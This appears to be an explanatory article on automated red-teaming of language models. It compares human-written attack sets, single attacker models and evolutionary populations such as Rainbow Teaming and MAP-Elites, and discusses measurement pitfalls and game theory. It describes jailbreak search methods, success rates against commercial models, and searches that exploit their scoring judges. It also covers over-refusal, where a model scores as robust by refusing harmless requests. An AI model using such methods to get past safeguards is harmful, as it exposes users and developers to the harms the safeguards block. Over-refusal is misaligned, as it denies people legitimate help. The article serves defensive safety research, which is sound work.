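# Evolved populations of attacks compared with standard red-teaming and adversarial fine-tuning of language models

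## Red-teaming, adversarial fine-tuning and how robustness is measured

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it mostly consists of writing prompts to draw out something the developer trained the model to refuse, such as help with a fraud or a weapon. Developers count how often the attacks work, then train the model further on those attacks so that it responds safely next time. This further training is usually called adversarial fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes a loop in which one model generates attacks, the developer fine-tunes a model on them, and the process repeats.

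People can write the attacks that feed the loop, a single automated attacker can generate them, or an evolutionary search can keep a population of attacks, varying and selecting among them each round. Whether the population is worth the extra effort is hard to judge without some vocabulary and an understanding of how hard the main measure is to interpret.

The model under attack is the *target*. A model or filter being trained to resist attacks is a *defender*, and often one model is both. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and the attacker is the user. In a *prompt injection*, the user is the victim of someone who has planted an instruction in material the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. The instruction diverts the model from the user's task, perhaps into sending private data elsewhere. A *judge*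 decides whether an attack produced the unwanted behaviour. The judge may be a person, a classifier, another language model with a written rubric, or a few lines of code that look for phrases of refusal. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful.

### What a success rate depends on

Allowing more attempts per goal raises the measured attack success rate even when the target model stays the same. Suppose a model is tested on 100 harmful goals, and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success. With one attempt per goal, the expected success rate is 5%. If a goal counts as met when any of ten attempts works, the expected rate rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With fifty attempts, it is about 92%.

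If each independent try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much a comparison between attacks can depend on which of these two probabilities is reported. In one published comparison they analysed, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new attack had 392 sampled responses per goal in which to succeed, while the older one had a single response.

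The one-try figure does not even settle what the many-try figure will be. A different target might give way every time on five of the 100 goals and never on the other 95. It too scores 5% on one try, and it still scores 5% after fifty. Real models can be closer to the first kind. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak at all, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old open model from Meta, and sampled 50 responses to each at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best specialised jailbreak in the study they were re-examining had reached 88%, with a somewhat different judge. (Many of the requests were also rather mild, as they point out, which probably inflates both numbers.)

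Measured attack success also depends on the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight judges from the research literature over identical outputs. On the same 520 responses from Llama 3, one popular classifier counted 1.9% as successes, OpenAI's moderation tool counted 7.7%, and a human annotator counted 5.0%. The two tools also gave conflicting results on whether Llama 3 was safer than Llama 2, while the human labels showed hardly any difference between the models. Part of the disagreement was error, since the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The human labels came from only one person, so they aren't a definitive reference either. A gap of a few percentage points between two studies with different judges may not reflect any real difference.

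A model could get a perfect robustness score by refusing everything. *Over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, is a common side effect of safety training. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.89, across 32 models, between a model's safety score and its rate of over-refusal. However, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives outright refusal rates of only 2.3% to 4.3% for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and some of those prompts may have deserved a refusal. Still, a drop in attack success is hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate.

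### Attacks that people write

The older of the two standard approaches uses crowdworkers to attack the model. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 American crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which gives harmful replies low scores, and then used reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards replies with high scores. Other projects train the model more directly, by pairing each attack with a safe answer and fine-tuning the model to give that answer.

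The workers produced 38,961 attacks. Assistants trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, a trend that plain models did not show. The attacks did not cover everything that can go wrong, though. About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of them. A few filled in one template repeatedly, which made sense because they were paid by the task. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python. Anthropic's own staff found that role-play attacks worked on the reinforcement-trained assistant, but the data contained none. Raters also did not agree well on which attacks had succeeded (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement).

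More money and more people could fill particular gaps in a fixed attack set, but the set would still eventually stop being useful for training. Fine-tuning changes a model where its answer differs from the wanted one, so once the defender answers every prompt in the set safely, further passes have almost nothing to correct. The defender may also have learned to recognize the wording of those attacks rather than what they ask for, in which case a reworded version will still get through.

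### Attacks that a model writes

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced crowdworkers with a second model. This attacker model generated test questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Both attacker and target were versions of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Prompting alone produced half a million questions, of which 3.7%, or more than 18,000, drew an offensive answer.

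The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the classifier's score. Its success rate rose above 40%, but it now relied on one approach, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

This collapse follows from the reward. An attacker that maximises its expected success gains nothing from a second kind of attack if the first works more often. Perez and colleagues penalised the attacker for drifting away from its starting behaviour. The 40% figure comes from the weakest penalty they tried. With the strongest, the questions were about as varied, and about as hard for the target, as those written by paid human adversaries. The designer can therefore get more variety by accepting a lower success rate. They also proposed fine-tuning the target on its failures, and training attacker and target jointly, but did neither.

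*MART*, or multi-round automatic red-teaming (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), combined red-teaming with adversarial fine-tuning. The attacker and target started from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and people supplied about 2,400 attack prompts, 1,700 of them for training. In each round, the attacker wrote prompts similar to those that had worked in the previous round, and the target answered them. One model scored each answer for safety and another for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers went into the attacker's training data, and answers that scored high on both scales went into the target's. The researchers then fine-tuned both models and began the next round. This is a simple form of *co-training*, in which attacker and defender each adapt to the other.

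| Share of unsafe answers | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To held-out attacks written by people | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| To the attacker's newest prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Helpfulness fell by 3–4% between the first and fourth rounds on the in-house test and barely changed on a public one. The safety figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the same scorer was used to select the training data and evaluate the result. In human evaluation, unsafe answers to the held-out attacks fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a drop of about half, compared with the 85% drop measured by the scorer.

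Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because too few attacks still worked to supply the next one. The results in the bottom row of the table may mean that the target became robust, or that the attacker stopped finding new attacks, since it learns to imitate its own recent successes and the loop doesn't reward new kinds of attack. The researchers suspected that further gains would need attacks from outside the loop. They also tested machine-optimised strings of odd characters that are attached to a harmful request. These strings showed the fixed-set problem on a small scale, as they were the most effective method in round one but stopped being effective after a single round of fine-tuning.

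### Why a fixed test can mislead

A fixed attack set can be used to test a model as well as to train it, and its usefulness runs out in the same way. The first limit is statistical. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change our beliefs about a model. Suppose a model produces harm on either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and the test has 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark. A model with the higher rate passes without a failure 59% of the time (0.999^520), and one with the lower rate does so 77% of the time. A clean result therefore lowers the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter. If the two rates are one in 100 and one in 200, the same result cuts the odds about fourteenfold. Fixed tests of ordinary size can thus settle questions about common failures but provide very little evidence about rare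 ones.

All of that assumes the test prompts resemble what attackers will send, and attackers change what they send when it fails. *Adaptive evaluation* therefore tests a finished defender with attacks found by searching against that same defender. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did this to 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

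Commercial models show the same gap at lower levels. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The study first appeared in June 2026 and was later expanded to include a third model. An uncensored open-weight model generated the attacks and received only the target's text output. One kind of attack put the request in a fixed disguise, such as an encoding or a stock role-play frame, regardless of the reply. Another reworded the request once, as persuasively as possible. The other two were adaptive. One repeatedly rewrote a prompt in response to the target's refusals, and the other grew a tree of candidate prompts and pruned the weak branches. Whenever a scorer inside the attack flagged a success, five judge models, each from a different company,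 reviewed it, and it counted only if at least four agreed.

| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% |
| Repeated rewriting (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% |

Both models would have seemed close to unbreakable if tested only with the fixed disguises. The contrast with the tree search is a little less stark than it looks, because each of the six disguises applied to a request counted as a separate attempt, whereas an entire search counted as one. But even if all 80 successful disguises against Opus 4.8 had fallen on different requests, the rate per request would be about 1%, against 8.5% for the search, which would reduce the gap from fiftyfold to eightfold. Some of the remaining gap probably comes more from fresh wording and extra tries than from adaptation, since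 about half of the search's successes against Fable 5 came at its first step, before it had much feedback to use.

Fable 5's apparent lead over Opus 4.8 needs a similar correction. Across the tree-search and persuasion attacks, Fable 5 returned any text only 56% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded at nearly the same rate against both models, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Returning nothing is a good response to a harmful request, but an evaluator learns little from it about how the model holds up once it engages. Newer models do not necessarily do better. Tree search succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 8.75% of requests and one-shot persuasion on 7.63%, though Franco used a newer attacker model for that round, which may account for part of the rise. All these rates are lower bounds, because the judges saw only what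 the scorer had flagged.

A developer can train a robust defender on attacks from three sources. A fixed attack set is easy to reuse but does not change as the defender improves. Single-adversary training uses one automated attacker, either frozen or learning, which can keep producing new prompts but tends to converge on the few that succeed. A population maintains many attacks or attackers and draws from them each round, with the aim of keeping the attacks varied despite selection.

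A fair comparison would start all three methods from the same model, give them equal numbers of attack attempts and training examples, and test the resulting models with an adaptive attacker that none of them trained against, reporting over-refusal alongside the results. Equal attempts matter most when the claim is about finding attacks, because an evolved population almost inherently makes many attempts, and repeated attempts alone can raise the success rate from 5% to 92%.

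## How a population of attacks is evolved

In an evolutionary search for attacks, the population usually consists of prompts. The starting population may come from a public set of harmful questions or from a language model. Each round, the algorithm picks some prompts as parents, makes new prompts from them, sends the new prompts to the target, and uses a judge's scores to decide which prompts to keep.

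Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, describe the loop in general form. Pₜ is the population in round t, and F is the fitness function, here the judge's score. A selection rule uses F to pick parents Mₜ from Pₜ. A variation rule turns the parents into offspring Qₜ. A survival rule then uses F again to choose the next population, Pₜ₊₁, from Pₜ and Qₜ together.

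New attacks come from *mutation*, which alters one parent, or *crossover*, which combines two. Random edits to a sentence mostly produce nonsense, so recent systems have a language model do the rewriting. These changes are much less random than biological mutations, but the search can only reach prompts that the rewriting model can produce and doesn't refuse to write.

The loop needs only a score for each prompt, so it can work on a commercial chatbot that returns only text. The score must distinguish degrees of success, however. If every prompt in the first round fails and the judge reports only failure, there is no basis for choosing among them. The score is also noisy because most targets sample their responses, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. A search that keeps the highest scores on record will therefore keep some prompts that succeeded by chance. Retesting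 the final collection with fresh responses would show how many.

### Searching for one best prompt

A genetic algorithm can evolve a population of prompts to find one strong attack, as *AutoDAN* (2023) does. A language model first creates the initial population by writing variations on existing jailbreaks. In each round, the algorithm copies a fixed share of the population, the highest-scoring prompts, unchanged into the next one and fills the remaining places by crossover and mutation. This copying, known as elitism, ensures that the best recorded score never gets worse. At the end, the algorithm returns the highest-scoring prompt.

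According to Dong and colleagues, the fitness score in *AutoDAN* is the likelihood that the target assigns to a desired response. To calculate it, the attacker needs access to the target's token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide.

A population under this kind of selection can lose its variety quickly. Suppose that one prompt in 100 starts a family whose members leave twice as many surviving descendants per round as other prompts do. The ratio of that family to all other prompts doubles each round, so the family grows from 1% of the population to a majority after seven rounds and 91% after ten. The reinforcement-trained attacker of Perez and colleagues lost variety for a similar reason. This loss matters a lot to a developer who wants training data, though not to an attacker who needs one working jailbreak.

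### MAP-Elites: one best solution per cell

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, observed that many evolutionary algorithms already encourage diversity, yet still tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions. Novelty search, by contrast, selects candidates only for being different. In red-teaming, that could produce a varied collection of prompts that the target handles safely.

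Their own algorithm, MAP-Elites, makes each candidate compete only with others of its kind. The user supplies two functions:

- The fitness f(x) measures how good a candidate x is.
- The descriptor d(x) lists the candidate's features, such as its size or its subject. (Mouret and Clune write b(x), but the red-teaming literature uses d(x).)

The user also divides each feature into intervals or categories, which together form a grid. For each cell z, the algorithm searches for the x that maximises f(x) subject to d(x) = z. The best x found so far in a cell is its *elite*, and the grid with its elites is the *archive*.

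One of Mouret and Clune's examples is a search for fast robots, with height and weight as the features. The algorithm looks for the fastest tall, heavy robot, the fastest tall, light robot, and so on. It keeps a slow robot until it finds a faster one of the same height and weight.

The search starts by placing some random candidates in their cells. It then picks a filled cell at random, makes an altered copy x′ of the elite there, and measures f(x′) and d(x′). If the cell at d(x′) is empty or holds a weaker candidate, x′ becomes the elite of that cell. Otherwise the algorithm discards x′.

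The archive serves as the population, and its structure slows the takeover described above. Each cell holds only one elite, and every elite is equally likely to become a parent. With 100 filled cells, each elite supplies 1% of the parents on average, however strong it is.

The offspring may also fall in a different cell from the parent, which Mouret and Clune call "goal switching". Mediocre candidates are therefore worth keeping, because a small change may turn a poor solution for one cell into an excellent solution for another. They cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together produced better solutions in each cell than searching each cell separately.

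A cell can stay empty because no candidate with those features exists or because the search has failed to find one. Similarly, an empty or weak cell in a red-teaming archive may mean that the target resists that kind of attack or that the search was poor at producing it. Diversity is guaranteed only for the features in d(x), so two prompts in different cells could be nearly the same in every other respect.

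### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted MAP-Elites to attacks on language models. Its main archive is a 10 by 10 grid, with risk categories (such as fraud and scams, self-harm, and cybercrime) on one axis and attack styles (such as slang, role play, misspellings and hypothetical scenarios) on the other. Each cell holds one prompt and the target's response to it. One language model, the mutator, rewrites the prompts, and another acts as judge. Both were versions of Llama 2 70B.

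At the start of each iteration, the algorithm draws a parent prompt uniformly at random from the archive, say from the cell for criminal planning and role play. It also draws a cell to try to fill, say fraud and scams with misspellings. The mutator then rewrites the parent once for each feature, first changing the subject to fraud and then adding misspellings to the result.

The algorithm next checks whether the new prompt is a near-copy of its parent. It uses the standard BLEU score to measure how many word sequences the two share, and discards the new prompt if the overlap is too high. This filter removed about 24% of candidates. Without it, the search reused its most effective prompts across many cells with only small changes, so the grid alone did not keep the collection varied.

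If the new prompt passes, it goes to the target. The judge then compares the target's response with the stored response to the prompt currently in the fraud-and-misspellings cell, and picks the more harmful response without considering the prompts. Language models can favour whichever answer comes first, so the judge repeats the comparison with the order swapped, and the majority verdict counts. If the new prompt wins, it replaces the one in the cell. The parent stays in its own cell either way.

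This procedure departs from standard MAP-Elites in two important ways. First, MAP-Elites makes a candidate and then measures where it belongs, while Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell in advance and instructs the mutator to write a prompt for it. Samvelyan and colleagues had three reasons for this. They avoided relying on a classifier that might misfile prompts, they stopped the mutator from neglecting whole categories, and they could direct effort to cells where the attacks were still weak. (The printed formula makes the probability of choosing cell z proportional to e^(F[z]/t), where F[z] is the cell's fitness and t a temperature. With a positive t that would favour the *strong* cells, so a minus sign is probably missing.)

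The drawback is that a cell's label records only what the mutator was instructed to do. A prompt is in the misspellings column because the mutator was supposed to misspell it, even if it didn't. One of the two classifiers used for the final evaluation, Llama Guard, checked that the response violated the assigned risk category, but neither checked the attack style.

The second departure is to use comparisons instead of scores. A score with a fixed maximum stops being useful once prompts reach that maximum. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a version that replaced an archived prompt whenever Llama Guard gave the response to the new one a higher probability of being unsafe. The resulting prompts scored higher with Llama Guard but lower with GPT-4, which suggests that the search was exploiting the scorer. The archive also soon almost stopped changing.

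When the judge compares two responses, it has to pick a winner even if both are harmless, so a full cell does not imply a successful attack. The judge's verdicts may also be inconsistent. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the cell holds the winner of the latest comparison, which may not be the best prompt tried there.

#### How many tries each cell gets

The main experiments ran for 2,000 iterations, or about 20 per cell. In most experiments each iteration processed a batch of 16 prompts, so a cell received about 320 candidates on average, of which roughly 240 passed the filter and reached the target. Each iteration took two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, so a full run made 14,000 batched calls, equivalent to about 224,000 single calls.

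The main search result, that over 90% of the prompts in the final archives worked, is less impressive given the number of tries. If each candidate had an independent 1% chance of success, and the judge recognised and kept every success, then after 240 tries per cell, 1 − 0.99^240, or 91%, of the cells would hold a working attack without any evolution. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, because a version that wrote every candidate from scratch did worse over the same number of iterations.

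### Species instead of a grid

Researchers have to define the rows and columns of a grid before the search begins. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), the groups form during the search instead. The method borrows the idea of species from biology. It groups similar prompts together and protects several groups at once.

The algorithm measures how similar two prompts are by first converting each into an embedding, a list of numbers (384 here) that is similar for texts with related meanings. A moderation tool also gives the target's response to each prompt eight scores for toxicity and related attributes. The distance between two prompts is 0.7 times the difference between their embeddings plus 0.3 times the difference between their responses' scores.

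The fittest member of each species is its leader. A new prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the leader. If it is close to none of them, it goes into a reserve pool, where it may later found a species of its own. Several further rules stop the groups from multiplying or stagnating:

- A species keeps at most 25 members, and the weakest leave first.
- Two species merge when their leaders become too similar.
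- A species that has supplied parents for seven generations without improving is frozen. Its prompts stay in the collection but no longer produce offspring, which frees queries for other groups.

The search's objective is to maximise the sum of the best fitness in each species while keeping the species a minimum distance apart. This resembles the objective of MAP-Elites, except that the species act as cells with movable borders. In a small first trial, the search with species found more extreme and more varied prompts than the same search without them.

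The method used to group prompts into species matters a great deal. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers, compares the leader method with a density-based method, which joins prompts through chains of close neighbours. If A resembles B and B resembles C, A and C can end up in the same species even though they have little in common. The paper also compares embeddings with a second measure of similarity, in which a language model estimates whether each prompt logically implies the other. With this second measure, the density method put nearly all the grouped prompts in a single species.

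The later version also changes how it picks parents depending on how the scores have been changing. It takes them from one random species, the best species, or three different species. Using three species allows crossover between prompts that a search within one species would never combine.

Grouping attacks into species removes the need to list every category in advance, so in principle it can preserve a kind of attack that nobody thought to name. But whoever chooses the distance measure still decides which attacks count as different. Embeddings are good at separating topics, so two prompts about different crimes may be far apart even if they use the same trick, and a defender trained on both might learn about only one method of attack.

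### Training the attacker for variety

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to distance measures in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*. They argue that prompts can differ in wording or embeddings without differing in attack strategy or type of harm. They again use a grid of named categories, with 14 types of risk and 11 attack styles making 154 cells, but their method mainly produces models that write attacks rather than a set of prompts. Once trained, these models can write new prompts without another search.

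The attackers first go through fine-tuning on example prompts, each labelled with its risk category and style. Reinforcement learning follows. At each step an attacker receives a category c and a style s and writes a prompt x, to which the target gives a response y. The reward is the expected value, over the target's possible responses, of

p(c | x, y) × p(s | x) × r(x, y)

The first factor is a classifier's probability that the exchange belongs to the assigned risk category, the second is the probability that the prompt uses the assigned style, and the third is the probability that the response is unsafe.

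Multiplying the three scores discourages the attacker from reusing a successful style when the assignment calls for a different one. Suppose the assignment calls for slang, but the attacker writes a very effective role-play prompt. With an unsafe score of 0.9, a category match of 0.8 and a style match of 0.05, the prompt receives a reward of 0.036. A weaker prompt that does use slang, with values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, receives 0.432, twelve times as much. If the reward depended only on the unsafe score, the role-play prompt would receive more. The method works only as well as the classifiers do, and the style classifier is only a general-purpose language model given a list of styles and two examples.

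Wang and colleagues trained four attackers, all starting from GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, and divided the 11 styles among them. Every 400 training steps, they measured which styles each attacker produced most often and reassigned the styles accordingly, so each attacker could specialise.

Only the attackers are trained here, not the target, and MAP-Elites supports this training by storing the attackers' past examples. Each cell holds several prompts, and when it is full, a new prompt replaces the least harmful one. About half of the training steps reuse prompts from this store. Without the cells, a store that kept only the highest-scoring prompts could fill up with one kind of attack, and the attackers would keep practising it.

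### Three meanings of "population"

The word "population" can refer to quite different things in this literature, and evidence for one does not automatically carry over to the others.

A population of attacks can be a collection of prompts that evolves while the weights of the mutator, judge and target models stay fixed. All the improvement then comes from changes to the stored prompts. AutoDAN, Rainbow Teaming and the searches that use species all work this way.

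A population can also be several models that train side by side, such as the four attackers of Wang and colleagues. *GPT-Red* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a single attacker alongside a varied population of defenders. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trains four attackers against four defenders. Most of its experiments concern flaws hidden in computer code, but some test the method on jailbreaks. Each attacker or defender is an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights (about 0.1% of the total) on top of a shared frozen model. The adapters improve mainly through reinforcement learning, but a periodic tournament also replaces the weakest adapter with a mutation of another or a crossover of two.

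The third meaning is a collection of *historical opponents*, which are earlier versions of an attacker or defender saved during training. These need no mutation or crossover. They are useful for measurement because a defender's rising reward, like the falling attack rates in MART, may only mean that its attacker has stopped improving. Pahwa and colleagues therefore also measure progress against historical opponents and an outside attacker, neither of which gets weaker when the current attacker stalls. *GPT-Red* also tests saved attackers against earlier and later defenders. Saved opponents can also be used in training, so that a model has to keep beating old strategies as well as the latest one.

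| Method | What varies, and how | What is selected | Does the defender learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoDAN* | Prompts, by mutation and crossover | The highest-scoring prompts, and finally just one | No |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Prompts, by mutation | The winner of each comparison within a cell | Not during the search; they fine-tuned a model on the results afterwards |
| Shelar and Desell | Prompts, by mutation and crossover | Parents, by species and score | No |
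| Wang and colleagues | Four attackers, by reinforcement learning | The most harmful prompts in each cell, for reuse in training | No |
| *GPT-Red* | One attacker and several defenders, by reinforcement learning | Successful behaviour, through the reward | Yes |
| Pahwa and colleagues | Four attackers and four defenders, by reinforcement learning, with some mutation and crossover | Successful behaviour, through the reward, and the stronger adapters | Yes |

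The last column marks a change in the problem as well as in the method. Dong and colleagues describe co-evolution with a pair of update rules. If Aₜ is the population of attacks in round t and Dₜ the population of defences, then

Aₜ₊₁ = U_A(Aₜ; Dₜ) and Dₜ₊₁ = U_D(Dₜ; Aₜ)

where U_A and U_D are the procedures that update each side. When the defender is frozen, D is a constant and only the first rule operates. An attack's expected score then stays the same from round to round, and an archive can safely keep its best finds.

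Once the defender is updated, the old scores are out of date. A prompt that scored highest in its cell against an earlier defender may fail against the current one, yet still block a newer prompt that would work. The search could use extra queries to retest its elites after every update and remove those that fail. But a removed attack may work again later if the defender loses its resistance while training on something else, and the search would then have to rediscover it.

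## What game theory and earlier co-evolution research predict

Long before language models, researchers in game theory and evolutionary computation studied rivals that adapt to each other, including game players, sorting programs and simulated robots. Their work provides the main theoretical argument for training against a population, but it also suggests cases where a population should add little.

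### Robust training as a min-max problem

Dong and colleagues give the standard formula for adversarial training. For jailbreaks, the goal becomes

min_θ E_x [ max_a S(θ, x, a) ]

θ stands for the defender's weights, x for a harmful request, a for an attack that uses that request, and S for the probability that the attack succeeds. The inner maximum gives the success probability of the best attack for each request, E_x averages this over requests, and the outer minimum selects the defender with the lowest average.

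Nobody can search all possible prompts for the inner maximum, so developers approximate it with an attacker model and train the attacker and defender in turns. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), for example, describes a method for language models that freezes the defender while the attacker trains and gives the two sides opposing rewards. If a judge gives an attack a score of A, the attacker receives A and the defender receives 1 − A. On harmless requests, the defender receives a reward for helpfulness instead, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

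A game is *zero-sum* when one side's gain always equals the other's loss. Developers don't have to set up the contest between attacker and defender that way, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the two sides reward functions that need not be exact opposites. But the strongest guarantees in game theory are for two-player zero-sum games.

### How taking turns can go in circles

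A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. If each side keeps switching to its best response to the other's latest strategy, training may never settle.

Suppose attacks come in three kinds: role play, encodings and persuasion. A developer can build three defenders, each tuned to one kind. The success rates below are invented for illustration.

| | Role play | Encodings | Persuasion |
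|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play defender | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Encoding defender | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| Persuasion defender | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Even mixture of the three | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The developer starts with the role-play defender, so the attacker switches to encodings and succeeds 70% of the time. The developer responds with the encoding defender, and the attacker switches to persuasion, which also succeeds 70% of the time. Role play succeeds 70% of the time against the persuasion defender, so the developer returns to the role-play defender and the cycle repeats. Each round of training cuts the success of the latest attack from 70% to 10%, which would look excellent on the developer's charts, but the worst-case success rate stays at 70%.

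If the developer instead picks one of the three defenders at random for each request, every attack succeeds 40% of the time. No other mixture has a better worst case, because an attacker who chooses evenly among the three attacks succeeds 40% of the time against any defender. The two even mixtures form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. (Retries would still erode the benefit: with five tries and a fresh draw each time, the attacker gets through 92% of the time.)

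The example assumes that the developer can choose only among those three defenders. A single model trained on all three kinds of attack together might learn all three defences. If it could hold every attack to 10%, it would beat the specialists and the mixture, and the cycle would disappear.

A cycle therefore requires that learning one defence weakens another. This may happen because fine-tuning on new attacks overwrites what the model learned from old ones. In that case, keeping the old attacks in the training data might be enough to prevent the cycle, and a saved list of prompts could work as well as a population of attackers. Alternatively, all three defences together might cause too many refusals of harmless requests. The defences would then conflict even if the model forgot nothing, and several defenders could do better than any one.

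It is unclear how often real contests cycle. Cebra and Strang (2022), in *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity*, observe that most real-world competitive systems are mainly *transitive*: if A beats B and B beats C, A usually beats C. They propose that similar competitors tend to form hierarchies. But contests that look like hierarchies can still contain exceptions. In Go, researchers have built programs that defeat superhuman programs but lose to human amateurs.

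### Training against a pool of opponents

The *double oracle* algorithm, which *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) credits to McMahan and colleagues in 2003, avoids the cycle by keeping old strategies. Each side starts with a small set of strategies. The algorithm finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to those sets, adds each side's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, and repeats.

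In the invented example, it might start with only the role-play attack and the role-play defender. The attacker adds encodings, which succeed 70% of the time, and the developer responds by adding the encoding defender. The equilibrium mixture uses the role-play defender a third of the time and the encoding defender the rest. Persuasion succeeds against that mixture 60% of the time, so the attacker adds it. Rebalancing the two defenders lowers the worst-case success rate to 50%, and adding the persuasion defender lowers it to 40%.

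In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out that double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in two-player games with finitely many strategies, but may have to list every strategy first. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it has to list all three. There are far too many possible prompts to list them all.

Their own method, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), replaces the list of moves with a list of trained players. Each round, reinforcement learning trains a new player against opponents drawn from the other side's pool. The new player joins its own pool, the algorithm estimates how it fares against each opponent, and a solver updates the probabilities for drawing opponents. Several familiar training schemes differ only in those probabilities:

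- Drawing only the newest saved opponent gives repeated best responses, the scheme that cycles in the example.
- Drawing all saved opponents equally often gives *fictitious play*, which is close to training against historical opponents.
- Drawing opponents from the equilibrium mixture gives double oracle.

A player trained only against equilibrium opponents never practises against strategies that the equilibrium leaves out, so Lanctot and colleagues gave every saved player at least a small chance of being chosen as an opponent.

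They also showed how badly players can overfit to a training partner. In a laser-tag game, they trained pairs of agents in separate runs that differed only in random seed, then swapped partners between runs. The agents lost 34% of their reward on the smallest map and 72% on the largest. A parallel version of PSRO reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15%. Using only the last player from each pool, instead of the mixture, kept the losses between 12% and 27% across the three maps. The single-player result matters for language models because developers would usually rather deploy one model than several. In two other games, which needed little coordination, independently trained agents lost almost nothing when they changed partners.

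League training adds opponents that specialise in finding the main player's weaknesses. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft, against a population of these "exploiters". The equivalent for a language model would be an attacker that trains only against the current defender and adds the attacks it finds to the pool.

All these methods depend on the quality of the best responses. PSRO only approximates them, so if the attacker's training never finds a certain kind of jailbreak, the apparent equilibrium offers no protection against it.

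### Several adversaries instead of one

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, compared one adversary with several in robot control. Their example is a robot learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean that way and may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction. With several adversaries, if the robot leans north, another adversary benefits from blowing from the south, so the robot has to learn to walk carefully whatever the wind does.

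The method starts several adversary networks from random weights. For each practice run, it picks one at random to interfere with the robot's movements and trains that adversary alongside the robot. It uses no mutation, selection or bonus for variety. The total amount of practice stays the same however many adversaries there are.

Robots trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained against three adversaries coped with those three and with adversaries from other runs. The researchers then tested the robots with changes in friction that the adversaries probably could not have imitated. They included a baseline, domain randomisation, in which the robot trains on random samples from a range of conditions chosen by people.

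| Average reward on held-out tests | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The best population beat the single adversary by 75% for Hopper, 13% for Half-Cheetah and only 2% for Ant. For Hopper, performance rose with up to three adversaries and then roughly declined, perhaps because each one got less training. Domain randomisation did best on two of the three robots, but it had the advantage of training on the same ranges of friction and mass that the researchers used to build the tests. On Half-Cheetah it did much worse than training with no adversary. By analogy, a hand-made attack set could beat a population when its makers know what attackers will do, and fail badly when they choose the wrong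 range of attacks.

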